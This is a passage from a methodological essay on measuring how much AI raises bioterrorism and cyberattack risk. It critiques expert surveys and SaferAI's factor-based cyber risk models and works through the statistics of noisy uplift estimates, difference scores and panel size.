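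The most serious weakness is that a pair of whole-harm forecasts doesn't show where the increase comes from. Two experts who both answer 0.3% and 1.5% appear to agree, but they may have different reasons. One may think AI would teach many more people how to make a virus. The other may think few people would master the laboratory work, but that AI would help already skilled people avoid detection. The first expert would want AI companies to block laboratory advice, while the second would see little point in that.

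In the worm survey, experts and superforecasters also gave similar estimates of the overall risk but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a destructive worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Halstead and Righetti discovered these disagreements only because they had also asked about those steps separately.

The survey questions about safeguards supply a little of the missing information. The large drop to 0.4% in the epidemic survey suggests that respondents thought attackers would need to get help from AI models or buy synthetic DNA. But the 0.4% forecast is for both safeguards together, so it doesn't show which would prevent more harm.

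A model that lists its steps is easier to dispute than the survey's 1.5%, which a critic can only answer with a different total. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimates that AI help with laboratory work and attack planning could raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. Most of the increase comes from the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, which rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic stays at 20%. A critic who thinks 981,000 is far too high can put in another number and see how the result changes.

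New evidence causes the same difficulty. If a laboratory trial finds that AI doesn't help novices, Righetti can lower one figure in the model and recalculate. The Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask its respondents for both probabilities again.

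## What happens when both probabilities are built from many smaller estimates?

A risk model with separate steps is easier to correct than a forecast of the whole harm, but someone has to estimate each step twice, once without AI and once with it. SaferAI tried this on one step of a cyberattack in March 2025. In December it published nine models of complete attacks, including two in which AI appeared to make attackers less dangerous.

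### One step of an attack

In the malware pilot's scenario, criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large company, install malware on its systems, and steal data or money or demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues divided this into six components: the number of criminal groups, how often each group tries, three probabilities of success, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the malware step, assuming the phishing had already worked and the group had full access to the AI's abilities.

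For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts imagined an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, which gives a rough ranking of difficulty. This table shows the final answers of the two discussion groups for the first four tasks. The baseline was 25% throughout.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
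|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

By the fourth task, the uplift on this step was 30 to 35 percentage points in one group and 8 in the other. Murray and colleagues report a probability of 40–65% for an AI that could solve nearly everything in Cybench.

A harder task didn't always lead to a higher estimate. Two members of Group A lowered their answers between the second task and the third. One explained that the third task took longer because it was tedious, but required less creativity. Other participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Some of the upward trend may therefore come from the order of the tasks.

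Expected damage is the product of six components, one of which is the malware step of the attack. If the other five stay fixed, whatever their values, raising the malware step from 25% to 30–35%, the estimate for the AI models of the time, multiplies expected damage by 1.2 to 1.4. Any help AI gives with phishing or stealing the data multiplies the total again.

### Four factors and nine scenarios

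The full method, which Murray and colleagues set out in six stages, applies the same idea to every part of an attack. Its central formula has four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and 5% of attempts succeed, each causing $200,000 of damage. Expected damage is then $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 110, the attempts per group to 24 and the success rate to 6%, expected damage rises to about $31.7 million. Each of these invented increases is 20% or less, but together they multiply the damage by 1.58. Uplift here is measured in expected annual damage, so it includes extra attacks and more damaging attacks as well as a higher chance of success.

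The work starts with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's nine scenarios range from an amateur who uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments to an elite state unit that steals missile designs from a weapons contractor. Others cover ransomware, stolen passwords, attacks that overload a website, and sabotage of the electricity grid.

SaferAI left out scenarios that seemed unrealistic and ones where it expected AI to add almost nothing. This was a sensible use of limited time, but an average of the nine results would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

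To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. It includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the attacker has completed the one before, and the model multiplies these probabilities. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five steps succeeds overall about 8% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 70% more than doubles the overall chance of success, to about 17%.

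The model's steps simplify real attacks. An intruder may move between computers many times, and each move may be easier than the last because the same trick works again, but the experts have to combine all of those moves into a single probability. The model also treats each step as either a success or a failure, although a sloppy break-in can succeed and still leave evidence that makes a later step harder.

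### The baseline values

The historical data behind the baseline values comes mostly from the two or three years before the models appeared. SaferAI assumes that any AI the attackers had in that period couldn't have solved even the easiest benchmark task in the models. SaferAI usually accepted the changes that a model's expert reviewer suggested.

Success rates are especially hard to find in this kind of data because calculating one requires knowing how many attacks failed, and attackers rarely publicize their failures. Missing failures make the estimated success rate too high, while successful attacks that victims don't disclose make it too low, so the baseline could be wrong in either direction.

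### The with-AI values

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the same factors for attackers who use AI, and nine agreed. They worked on one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its website, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom of around $100,000.

Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. They followed the IDEA protocol, answering in two rounds, giving a range with every best guess, and meeting between rounds in an online workshop run by superforecasters. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

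To limit the number of questions, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. AI can raise the success rate of such a step by a factor of at most about 1.18, because a probability can't exceed 100%. But these small omissions compound across steps. If an attack had three steps at 85% and AI made all three certain to succeed, leaving them out would hide a 63% increase in successful attacks.

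The five levels of ability came from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts received the hardest task that an imaginary AI could solve and assumed it could also solve every easier one. Real AI models can solve a hard task and fail easier ones. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used was from a coding agent built on OpenAI's o3. The agent had found the flaws in five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty.

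SaferAI converted this uneven result into a single level by adding up the ranks of the tasks the agent solved, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had failed twelve of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. An expert's estimate might therefore be accurate for that level but wrong for this agent.

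Some factors had no suitable benchmark. For example, neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI can negotiate a ransom, and the experts disagreed strongly about this factor. Some thought an AI that could find more valuable data would help persuade victims to pay. Others argued that payment depends on company policy, and that being good at coding no longer implies being good at writing.

SaferAI reports results for two levels of AI ability. The first is the state of the art in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested and the o3 agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI's risk models use from both benchmarks. The October 2025 level is now out of date because Claude Mythos and other models have since become much better at developing exploits. The hypothetical level may be a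 better guide to the best AI models of 2026.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI gave the model descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Using a model let SaferAI produce thousands of estimates, but most of the results therefore contain no with-AI estimates from people.

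### From ranges to a result

SaferAI combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and records the result. After many repetitions, the results show how likely different levels of expected damage are, given what the experts believe.

Taking all the values from one expert at a time changes the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change nothing. The first expects damage to rise 16-fold and the second expects no change, so the average multiplier is 8.5. If the computer drew each factor from either expert at random, the average would be only about 5.1, and most of the totals would mix the two experts' opinions into one that neither holds.

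SaferAI's main results are ratios of the mean expected damage with AI to the mean expected damage without it, so a result of 2 means that AI doubles the mean. The error bars cover the middle half of the with-AI estimates, also divided by the mean without AI. They therefore reflect uncertainty about the damage with AI, but not about the damage without it.

Suppose the middle half of the with-AI estimates runs from $2 million to $6 million a year and the baseline mean is $2 million. The error bar on the ratio then runs from 1 to 3, which suggests that AI almost certainly doesn't reduce the damage by much. But if the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from $1 million to $4 million, the ratio could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 6. The actual range depends on whether the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The baseline estimates do have ranges, so the narrower error bars leave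 out uncertainty that SaferAI has already measured.

The mean can also be a poor description of most of the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, more than three-quarters of the simulated totals in the human experts' distribution were below the mean, because a few very high totals pulled it up. Those high totals may be the most important part of the result, since a small chance of enormous damage is a good reason to worry, but a reader who sees only the ratio could mistake it for the increase that experts think most likely.

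### Why AI appeared to reduce risk

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected damage rose in most scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by an elite state unit. All the with-AI estimates for these two came from the language model.

Better defenses can't explain the decrease, because SaferAI's models hold defenses constant. The language model's written explanation was that current AI tools would hinder a skilled team, perhaps by misleading it or slowing it down. This is somewhat plausible, since the novices in the laboratory trial didn't clearly benefit from language models either. But an elite spy agency can stop using a tool that doesn't help, and the explanation itself included the point that such attackers could limit the problem. The language model's estimates for several factors were still slightly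 lower, and multiplying the factors together compounded these small reductions.

A second cause has nothing to do with attackers. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, SaferAI fits a curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is

mean = (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6

This table applies the formula to invented estimates of a single factor.

| | Low | Most likely | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
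| Without AI | 1 | 10 | 100 | 23.5 |
| With AI | 6 | 12 | 20 | 12.3 |

The most likely value rises by 20%, but the mean falls by almost half. The reason is the high end of the range. The baseline's high value of 100 contributes 16.7 to its mean of 23.5, while the with-AI high value of 20 contributes only 3.3. (SaferAI's procedure is slightly more complicated, since it stretches each range to allow for the expert's stated confidence, but the effect is the same.)

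SaferAI found that the language model often answered with a much narrower and more symmetric range than the baseline range it received with the question. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided because the data were poor.

The uncertainty in the baseline comes mainly from missing data about attacks, and giving the attackers an AI doesn't fill in that data. Someone who doesn't know whether a typical ransom is 10 or 100 without AI won't know it with AI either, so a narrower range would be justified only if AI somehow ruled out the extreme values. Raising the whole baseline range by 20% would give 1.2, 12 and 120, with a mean of 28.2, and the ratio would be 1.2 as expected. A model could enforce this by using the same uncertain baseline in both calculations.

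SaferAI says that friction and mismatched ranges together caused the two decreases. It doesn't report how large the decreases would have been with matching ranges, so readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from friction. The mismatch probably affects other scenarios too. Individual factors also fell in the models of data theft, stolen passwords and website attacks, but increases in other factors outweighed these decreases in the totals. A positive result can therefore be too low for the same reason that the other two were negative.

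Ranges can push the result up as well. Suppose the baseline estimates are 5, 10 and 15, with a mean of 10, and an expert answers 5, 10 and 45 for a powerful future AI. The mean rises to 15 although the most likely value hasn't changed. This increase may be reasonable, because the expert may think there is a real chance that the AI will turn out to be very dangerous. The human experts' estimates did become more spread out toward high values as the imaginary AI improved. But for such an expert, the uplift depends on the top of the range, and people find it hard to estimate extreme values.

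The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. SaferAI checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert who disagrees with the group isn't necessarily wrong, but one with a correlation near 0.08 gave about equally wide ranges whether or not the others agreed. Since the width of a range affects the mean of the estimate, some of the final uplift reflects how cautiously each expert sets ranges.

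### How small errors multiply

Even with well-matched ranges, small errors in each estimate can compound into a large error in their product. If the estimates of all four factors are 10% too low, their product is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of the true value. If AI actually multiplies damage by 1.5 and only the with-AI factors are too low, the estimated ratio will be 0.98, and an analyst would conclude that AI makes almost no difference.

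The ransomware model had ten estimated factors. If every estimate were 10% too low, the product would be 0.35 times its true value, and if every estimate were 10% too high, it would be 2.6 times its true value. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. With two factors 10% too high and two 10% too low, the product is 0.98 times its true value. The product is therefore most likely to be far off when something biases all the estimates in the same direction, such as a benchmark that makes AI look more useful to criminals than it is.

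Long questionnaires can also lead to much larger mistakes. One human expert gave a with-AI estimate that was a third of the baseline SaferAI had supplied, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. If the other eight experts thought AI would double that factor, this mistake would lower the average ratio for the factor from 2 to about 1.8. In a survey with only three experts, it would lower the average to about 1.4. Another expert gave identical answers for all five levels of AI on one factor. They may have concluded that the factor doesn't depend on AI, or they may have been tired.

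The language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI. This is inconsistent, because its instructions specified that the AI could solve the harder task and all the easier ones. SaferAI suggests that the model may have based its estimates partly on each task's relevance to the attack, or that its estimates may have reflected difficulty more accurately than the official ranking. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which makes it easy to keep answers in order. The steady rise is therefore not good evidence that they understood the tasks better than the model.

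Human and simulated experts can be compared only in the ransomware scenario. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

Those gaps multiply as well. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure, an elevenfold difference. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's. The close agreement on probabilities did little to narrow this gap, because the human and model estimates differed mainly on the number of attacks and their cost.

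SaferAI concludes that the language model's totals may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine scenarios. But the gap doesn't show that the humans were right, because the nine people were a convenience sample and nobody has compared either set of estimates with records of real attacks. SaferAI suggests using the numbers to compare risks, and advises against using them directly for decisions. Comparisons also require care, because an error that affects espionage more than phishing can change how the risks rank.

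### Should experts estimate the outcome directly?

When SaferAI presented the models online, a critic argued that experts would give better answers if SaferAI described the AI to them and asked how much annual damage to expect. The critic thought this was especially true when experts know much more about an AI than its benchmark scores, as they might for Claude Mythos. Dividing an attack into steps forces experts to answer a series of narrow questions, and the organizers then combine the answers in a way the experts might not accept.

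The critic mainly worried that the formula omits effects that could change the total enormously. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals may attempt it. Companies that are losing money may then spend more on defense, and attackers may run out of easy targets. Governments may intervene once the damage is large enough. Widely available AI may also help companies find flaws in their own software. A direct forecast can include these effects, while SaferAI's formula treats its factors as independent and defenses as fixed.

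Assuming independence can change the result even in a simple case. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, 100 gangs each collect one ransom of $100,000 a year, for a total of $10 million. In the other, larger ransoms attract more gangs, and 300 gangs each collect one ransom of $300,000, for a total of $90 million. Expected damage is therefore $50 million a year. Multiplying the average number of gangs (200) by the average ransom ($200,000), as if the two were independent, gives only $40 million.

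SaferAI accepts that assuming fixed defenses and independent factors is a serious limitation. Modeling the connections between factors would require experts to estimate how strong each connection is, and bad estimates might make the result worse. SaferAI also doubts that direct questions solve the problem. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, as the malware pilot showed, and a broad question gives them more freedom to imagine different attacks.

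SaferAI supports the use of narrow questions by reporting that its experts found them easier to answer and by citing studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they divided a problem into parts. Those studies are old and weren't about AI, and SaferAI hasn't tested whether their results apply here. It also concedes that the accuracy gained by asking small questions might be lost when the model combines the answers.

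SaferAI found it easier to reach agreement on narrow questions, but the critic didn't think this was a good reason to prefer them. The critic argued that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI would hide that disagreement by combining the steps with its own formula, which would make the result look more certain than it is. SaferAI replied that experts might disagree about the total only because they had imagined different scenarios, and that narrow questions help separate this from real disagreement about risk.

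Both have a point, and asking both kinds of question would help show which problem is larger. If an expert's step-by-step answers imply that damage will triple but they forecast no change, the organizers can ask why. The expert might have forgotten a step, or might expect defenders to respond in a way the model doesn't include.

SaferAI's stronger argument is that its models show where the risk comes from, which a single total does not. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI can divide the total increase among them by comparing logarithms. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the probability of success, damage rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The number of attackers contributes one of the three, so it accounts for a third of the increase on the logarithmic scale, and the probability of success accounts for the other two-thirds.

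In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates suggest that attackers without AI find it harder to gain higher privileges on a computer than to move between computers. With AI at the October 2025 level, moving between computers becomes the harder step. A company could use this to decide which defenses to strengthen.

But the usefulness of such findings depends on the estimates for the individual steps, which mismatched ranges can also distort. In some of the risk models that relied on the language model, AI appeared to reduce attackers' chances of getting into a system. SaferAI thinks the same combination of friction and narrow ranges may be responsible. A company that trusted this result might spend too little on keeping attackers out.

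SaferAI also defends its approach by comparing it with nuclear safety. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first study to estimate reactor risks systematically by assigning probabilities to each step of an accident. Its numbers drew heavy criticism, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed from such events.

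The critic thought that nuclear risk estimates rely much more on modeling than cyberattack estimates do. One reason this seems right is that engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, and those rates don't depend on whether anyone profits from the failure, whereas criminals change their behavior when attacks become more profitable. A model of cybercrime therefore needs frequent correction using data from real incidents.

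The method at least makes such correction possible. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded damage doesn't change, someone can go back through the model's factors and look for the mistake. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with incident data. It would also like to ask experts to forecast total damage directly and use those forecasts to find unrealistic parts of the models, but it hasn't had the time or money.

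## How much noise does the subtraction add?

Whether experts forecast the whole harm or estimate an attack step by step, they end by comparing two uncertain numbers. The error in the result depends on how large the errors in those numbers are and whether both numbers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### The variance of a difference

Let e0 be the error in the estimate of p0 and e1 the error in the estimate of p1. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives

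estimated gap = (p1 + e1) − (p0 + e0) = (p1 − p0) + (e1 − e0)

The error in the gap is therefore e1 − e0. Suppose both errors are zero on average, so that they are pure noise. The variance of the gap's error is then the average of (e1 − e0)², which expands to e0² + e1² − 2e0e1. The average of e0² is s0², where s0 is the standard deviation of the first error, and the average of e1² is s1². The average of e0e1 is r × s0 × s1, where r is the error correlation. So

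variance of the gap = s0² + s1² − 2 r s0 s1

If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and the variances simply add up. Subtracting the estimates doesn't subtract their noise.

The malware pilot makes a convenient illustration. Suppose the true probabilities were 25% without a language model and 30% with one, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. (The 10 points are invented, and so are the correlations in this table.)

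| Error correlation r | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the gap has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 points | 39% |
| 0 | 14.1 points | 36% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 points | 31% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 points | 21% |

If the errors are independent, AI would appear to make the criminals less successful in more than a third of such estimates. A correlation of 0.8 between the errors more than halves the noise, but the estimated difference still has the wrong sign about one time in five. When the two errors are equally large, the difference is less noisy than a single probability estimate only if the correlation is above 0.5.

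Even a perfect correlation may leave some noise. If s0 is 5 points, s1 is 15 points and r is 1, the standard deviation of the gap is 10 points. The two errors always go in the same direction, but one is three times as large as the other, so subtraction cancels only part of the larger error.

People who compare AI models use the same formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that two models tested on the same questions usually do poorly on the same ones, so their scores rise and fall together. This makes the difference between their scores more precise than if each model had answered different questions.

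When the same experts give both probabilities, organizers can estimate the noise in the difference without estimating the correlation r. They calculate each expert's gap and measure how much the gaps vary, which already accounts for the correlation. Readers can't do this if a survey publishes only a separate interval for each probability.

Separate intervals can also mislead, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Altman and Bland (2003) warn of this in *Interaction revisited*, a short guide for medical researchers. Suppose a panel's averages are 25% and 30%, each with a standard error (the standard deviation of the error in an average) of 2 points. The 95% intervals run from about 21% to 29% and from 26% to 34%, which overlap. If the correlation r is 0.8, the interval for the gap runs from 2.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. If r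 is 0, it runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. Altman and Bland's formula has no correlation term, and they say it shouldn't be applied to two estimates from the same people.

### How many experts would it take?

Averaging the answers of n experts divides the standard error of the gap by the square root of n, provided that the experts' errors are independent. For the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 2.5 points. With r = 0, that takes (14.1 / 2.5)², or about 32 experts. With r = 0.8, it takes (6.3 / 2.5)², or about 6.4, so 7 are enough. A gap half as large would need four times as many experts.

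A panel just large enough for the uplift to equal two standard errors would get the sign wrong only about 2% of the time, but its 95% interval would still include zero about half the time. For the interval to exclude zero 80% of the time, the panel would need about 63 experts at r = 0, or 13 at r = 0.8.

These figures also assume that the average is normally distributed with a known spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation in tests of AI models with fewer than a few hundred data points, and most expert panels are far smaller. If the spread is estimated only from seven experts' answers and there is no true gap, the measured gap will still be at least two standard errors from zero about 9% of the time, compared with about 5% for a large panel.

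Experts' errors are unlikely to be independent anyway, because the experts read the same briefing and discuss their answers. This is a different correlation from r, which links one person's two errors. Let c be the correlation between any two people's errors in the gap, and s the standard deviation of one person's error. Then

variance of the average gap = s² × [c + (1 − c) / n]

Only the second part shrinks as the panel grows. If c is only 0.1, 32 experts give about as much precision as 8 independent ones. With s = 14.1 points, even an unlimited panel would have a standard error of 4.5 points, almost as large as the gap in the example.

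Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Its 9,622 questions came from 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Forty experts from four discussion groups may likewise provide much less evidence than forty who worked alone.

If all the experts share a bias in one estimate but not the other, averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose AI adds nothing, but an impressive benchmark result leads every expert to set p1 too high by 4 points on average. With r = 0.8 and 100 otherwise independent experts, the standard error is 0.63 points. The panel would report an uplift of about 4 points, more than six standard errors from zero. A larger panel would make this false result look more certain.

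A baseline from a single source causes the same problem, because any error in it, such as an error in the malware pilot's 25%, affects every participant's uplift. If that figure has a standard deviation of 10 points and each expert's p1 has an independent error of the same size, the gap has a standard deviation of 10.7 points with seven experts, and adding more experts can't bring it below 10. If the experts anchored on the baseline, part of its error would carry into p1 and cancel in the subtraction. That would reduce the noise in the gap but make the experts' answers less informative about AI.

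### Noise in estimates of rare harms

An error of 10 percentage points is plausible for a 25% probability, but not for an annual risk of 0.3%. With rare harms, people are more likely to be wrong by a factor, answering 0.1% or 0.9% when the truth is 0.3%. The natural comparison is then the risk ratio, and logarithms turn the ratio into a difference:

ln(p1 / p0) = ln p1 − ln p0

The same variance formula applies, with s0 and s1 now measuring errors in the logarithms. Altman and Bland recommend this scale for risk ratios because the logarithms are usually closer to normally distributed.

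Their example shows how uncertain the comparison can be even with good data. In trials of hormone replacement therapy, the treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in younger women and by 12% in older women. The trials don't establish that the effect differed between the two groups, even though only the first reduction was statistically significant. Dividing the younger women's risk ratio by the older women's gives 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.17, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

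Suppose that one standard deviation of error is a factor of 3 in both p0 and p1, or ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on the log scale. The standard deviation of the log ratio is then 1.55 (a factor of 4.7) if the errors are independent, and 0.69 (a factor of 2) if their correlation r is 0.8. The table covers three possible true ratios. Its last two columns give the number of independent experts needed for the log ratio to equal two standard errors.

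| True risk ratio | Estimate below 1, r = 0 | Estimate below 1, r = 0.8 | Experts, r = 0 | Experts, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 1% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 16% | 21 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 45% | 40% | 291 | 59 |

With the same noise, four experts can detect a fivefold increase in risk, but detecting a 20% increase would take nearly three hundred. If small increases accumulate over several releases, a panel could miss each of them.

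Noise can also make a small uplift look large. If the true ratio is 1.2 and the errors are independent, a single expert's answers will imply a ratio of 5 or more about 18% of the time. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.8, this happens about 2% of the time. A fivefold increase in one expert's estimates is therefore weak evidence of a large uplift, unless we have reason to think most of the error cancels.

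Averaging the experts' ratios makes this worse. A ratio can be far above 1 but can't fall below zero, so the high errors outweigh the low ones. If AI has no effect and the errors are independent, the estimated ratio will average about 3.3, and adding experts won't lower that average. Averaging the logarithms avoids the problem, which is another reason to prefer the geometric mean. But the geometric mean can't correct a bias in the experts' logarithms.

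### Replacing negative uplift with zero

Replacing every negative uplift estimate with zero removes many of the errors that make uplift too low but keeps those that make it too high. An organizer may be tempted to do this because it is hard to see why access to an AI would make a criminal less successful.

Suppose the true gap is zero and its error has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Half the estimates will be positive, averaging 11.3 points, and half will be negative, averaging −11.3, so the overall average is zero. If the organizer sets the negative estimates to zero, the average becomes 5.6 points, even though AI has no effect. In general, this false uplift is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the standard deviation. Discarding the negative estimates is worse, because it leaves an average of 11.3 points.

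The effect is much smaller when AI is dangerous. With the same noise, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 8.5 on average, and a true gap of 30 points as 30.1. Because the rule makes harmless models look risky but hardly changes the results for dangerous ones, it also makes the two harder to tell apart.

A larger panel doesn't reduce the bias if the organizer applies the rule to each expert's answer. With no true effect, the results will still average about 5.6 points. It is much better to average the answers first and then apply the rule once. With 32 independent experts, this would reduce the false uplift to about 1 point.

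Experts may follow such a rule without being told to. In the malware pilot, none of the final answers for the first four tasks was below the 25% baseline. If the participants had thought the weakest imaginary model added nothing, and their errors had been independent, about half of them would have answered below 25% for that model. But they had seen the baseline and discussed the question, so their errors were probably not independent. They may also have reasoned that a gang can ignore a tool that doesn't help.

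That reasoning may be correct about the true uplift, but a noisy estimate can be negative even when the true value can't, and the negative estimates are needed to balance the ones that are too high. They can also help reveal faults in the method. Murray and colleagues reported the two cyberattack scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce expected damage, and they found the mismatch between the baseline and with-AI ranges while explaining those results. Replacing the two results with zero would have made that fault harder to find.

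Publishing only statistically significant gaps also exaggerates uplift. With a true gap of 5 points and a standard deviation of 14.1, an estimate has to be about 28 points from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. Any significant estimate is therefore more than five times the size of the true gap, and about one in six has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, and recommend calculating the risk of both when planning a study.

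*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these measures and favors testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. For uplift, that test often fits the decision better. A company that would withhold a model for an uplift of 5 points needs to know whether the uplift is above 5, not just above zero. That can take many more experts. If the true uplift is 8 points and the errors are independent, it takes 13 experts to put the uplift two standard errors above zero and 89 to put it two standard errors above 5 points.

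### Ranking scenarios by uplift

An analyst with nine attack scenarios may want to know where AI adds the most risk. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tested pupils before and after a course and wanted to know who had learned the most. They judge such scores by their reliability, which is the share of the variation between pupils that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. If the two tests have equal variances and independent errors, then

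reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If the two tests have a mean reliability of 0.8 and their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the difference is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. About two-thirds of the variation in the pupils' gains is therefore noise, even though both tests measure the pupils well.

Suppose each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is real and 0.2 is error, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7, or 0.6. The two errors contribute 0.4 of this, so only 0.2 reflects real differences in how much the pupils gained. The subtraction removed most of the real variation because it was common to both tests.

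The same can happen with attack scenarios. A poorly defended target is easier to attack with or without AI, so scenarios with a high p0 tend to have a high p1. Experts might rank the scenarios accurately by either probability but not by uplift.

The difference between two average reaction times can be much less reliable than either average. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* used the Stroop task, which compares people's speed when a word and its color match with their speed when they conflict. The average reaction times in each condition had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, while the difference scores and a related measure that adjusts one condition for another had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25.

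Correlation made the gap more precise before but makes a difference less reliable here because two kinds of correlation are involved. Subtraction removes noise when the errors are correlated, and it removes real differences between scenarios when the true values are correlated. This table keeps the variances from the pupil example and changes only the correlations.

| Correlation of true values | Correlation of errors | Correlation of estimates | Reliability of the difference |
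|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both changes raise the correlation between the estimates, but one halves the reliability and the other increases it by half. A high correlation between experts' estimates of p0 and p1 across scenarios therefore doesn't show whether the ranking is reliable. The standard formula assumes independent errors, so for the last row it would give a reliability of zero instead of 0.50.

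The average uplift can still be clear when the ranking of scenarios is unreliable. If AI added exactly 10 percentage points in every scenario, there would be no real differences to rank, and the reliability would be zero however small the errors were. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that, in psychological measurement, even a perfect measure can produce a difference score with a reliability near zero. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo, 1993) confirms that a test for an average difference can be powerful even when the individual differences have no reliability.

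### The dispute over difference scores

The criticism of difference scores goes back at least to a 1950 textbook by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) showed that subtracting a pupil's first score from the last can estimate the true gain poorly, and derived a better formula that uses both scores. A simpler correction multiplies each gain's distance from the average gain by the reliability. If the reliability is 0.33 and a scenario's estimated uplift is 9 points above the average, the best guess is that its true uplift is about 3 points above the average.

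Lord thought unreliable differences could still be useful. In *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (1958), he calculated how often they would lead to correct judgments about individual students. A similar calculation is possible for attack scenarios. If true uplifts and errors are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.33 puts two randomly chosen scenarios in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for a reliability of 0.8. An analyst could reasonably use a ranking with a reliability of 0.33 to decide which scenario to study next, but should hesitate to base a large defense budget on it.

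Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"—Or Should We?*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, even after adjustment. They also distinguished "linked" measurements, such as two scores from the same sitting or the same observer, from independent ones. Linked measurements usually share some error, which makes the difference between them more reliable. In uplift studies, two probabilities from the same expert are linked, while a historical baseline and an expert's p1 usually are not. Linked errors can also go in opposite directions. In Cronbach and Furby's example, a pupil tested on reading speed and comprehension with the same passage may gain on one at the expense of the other.

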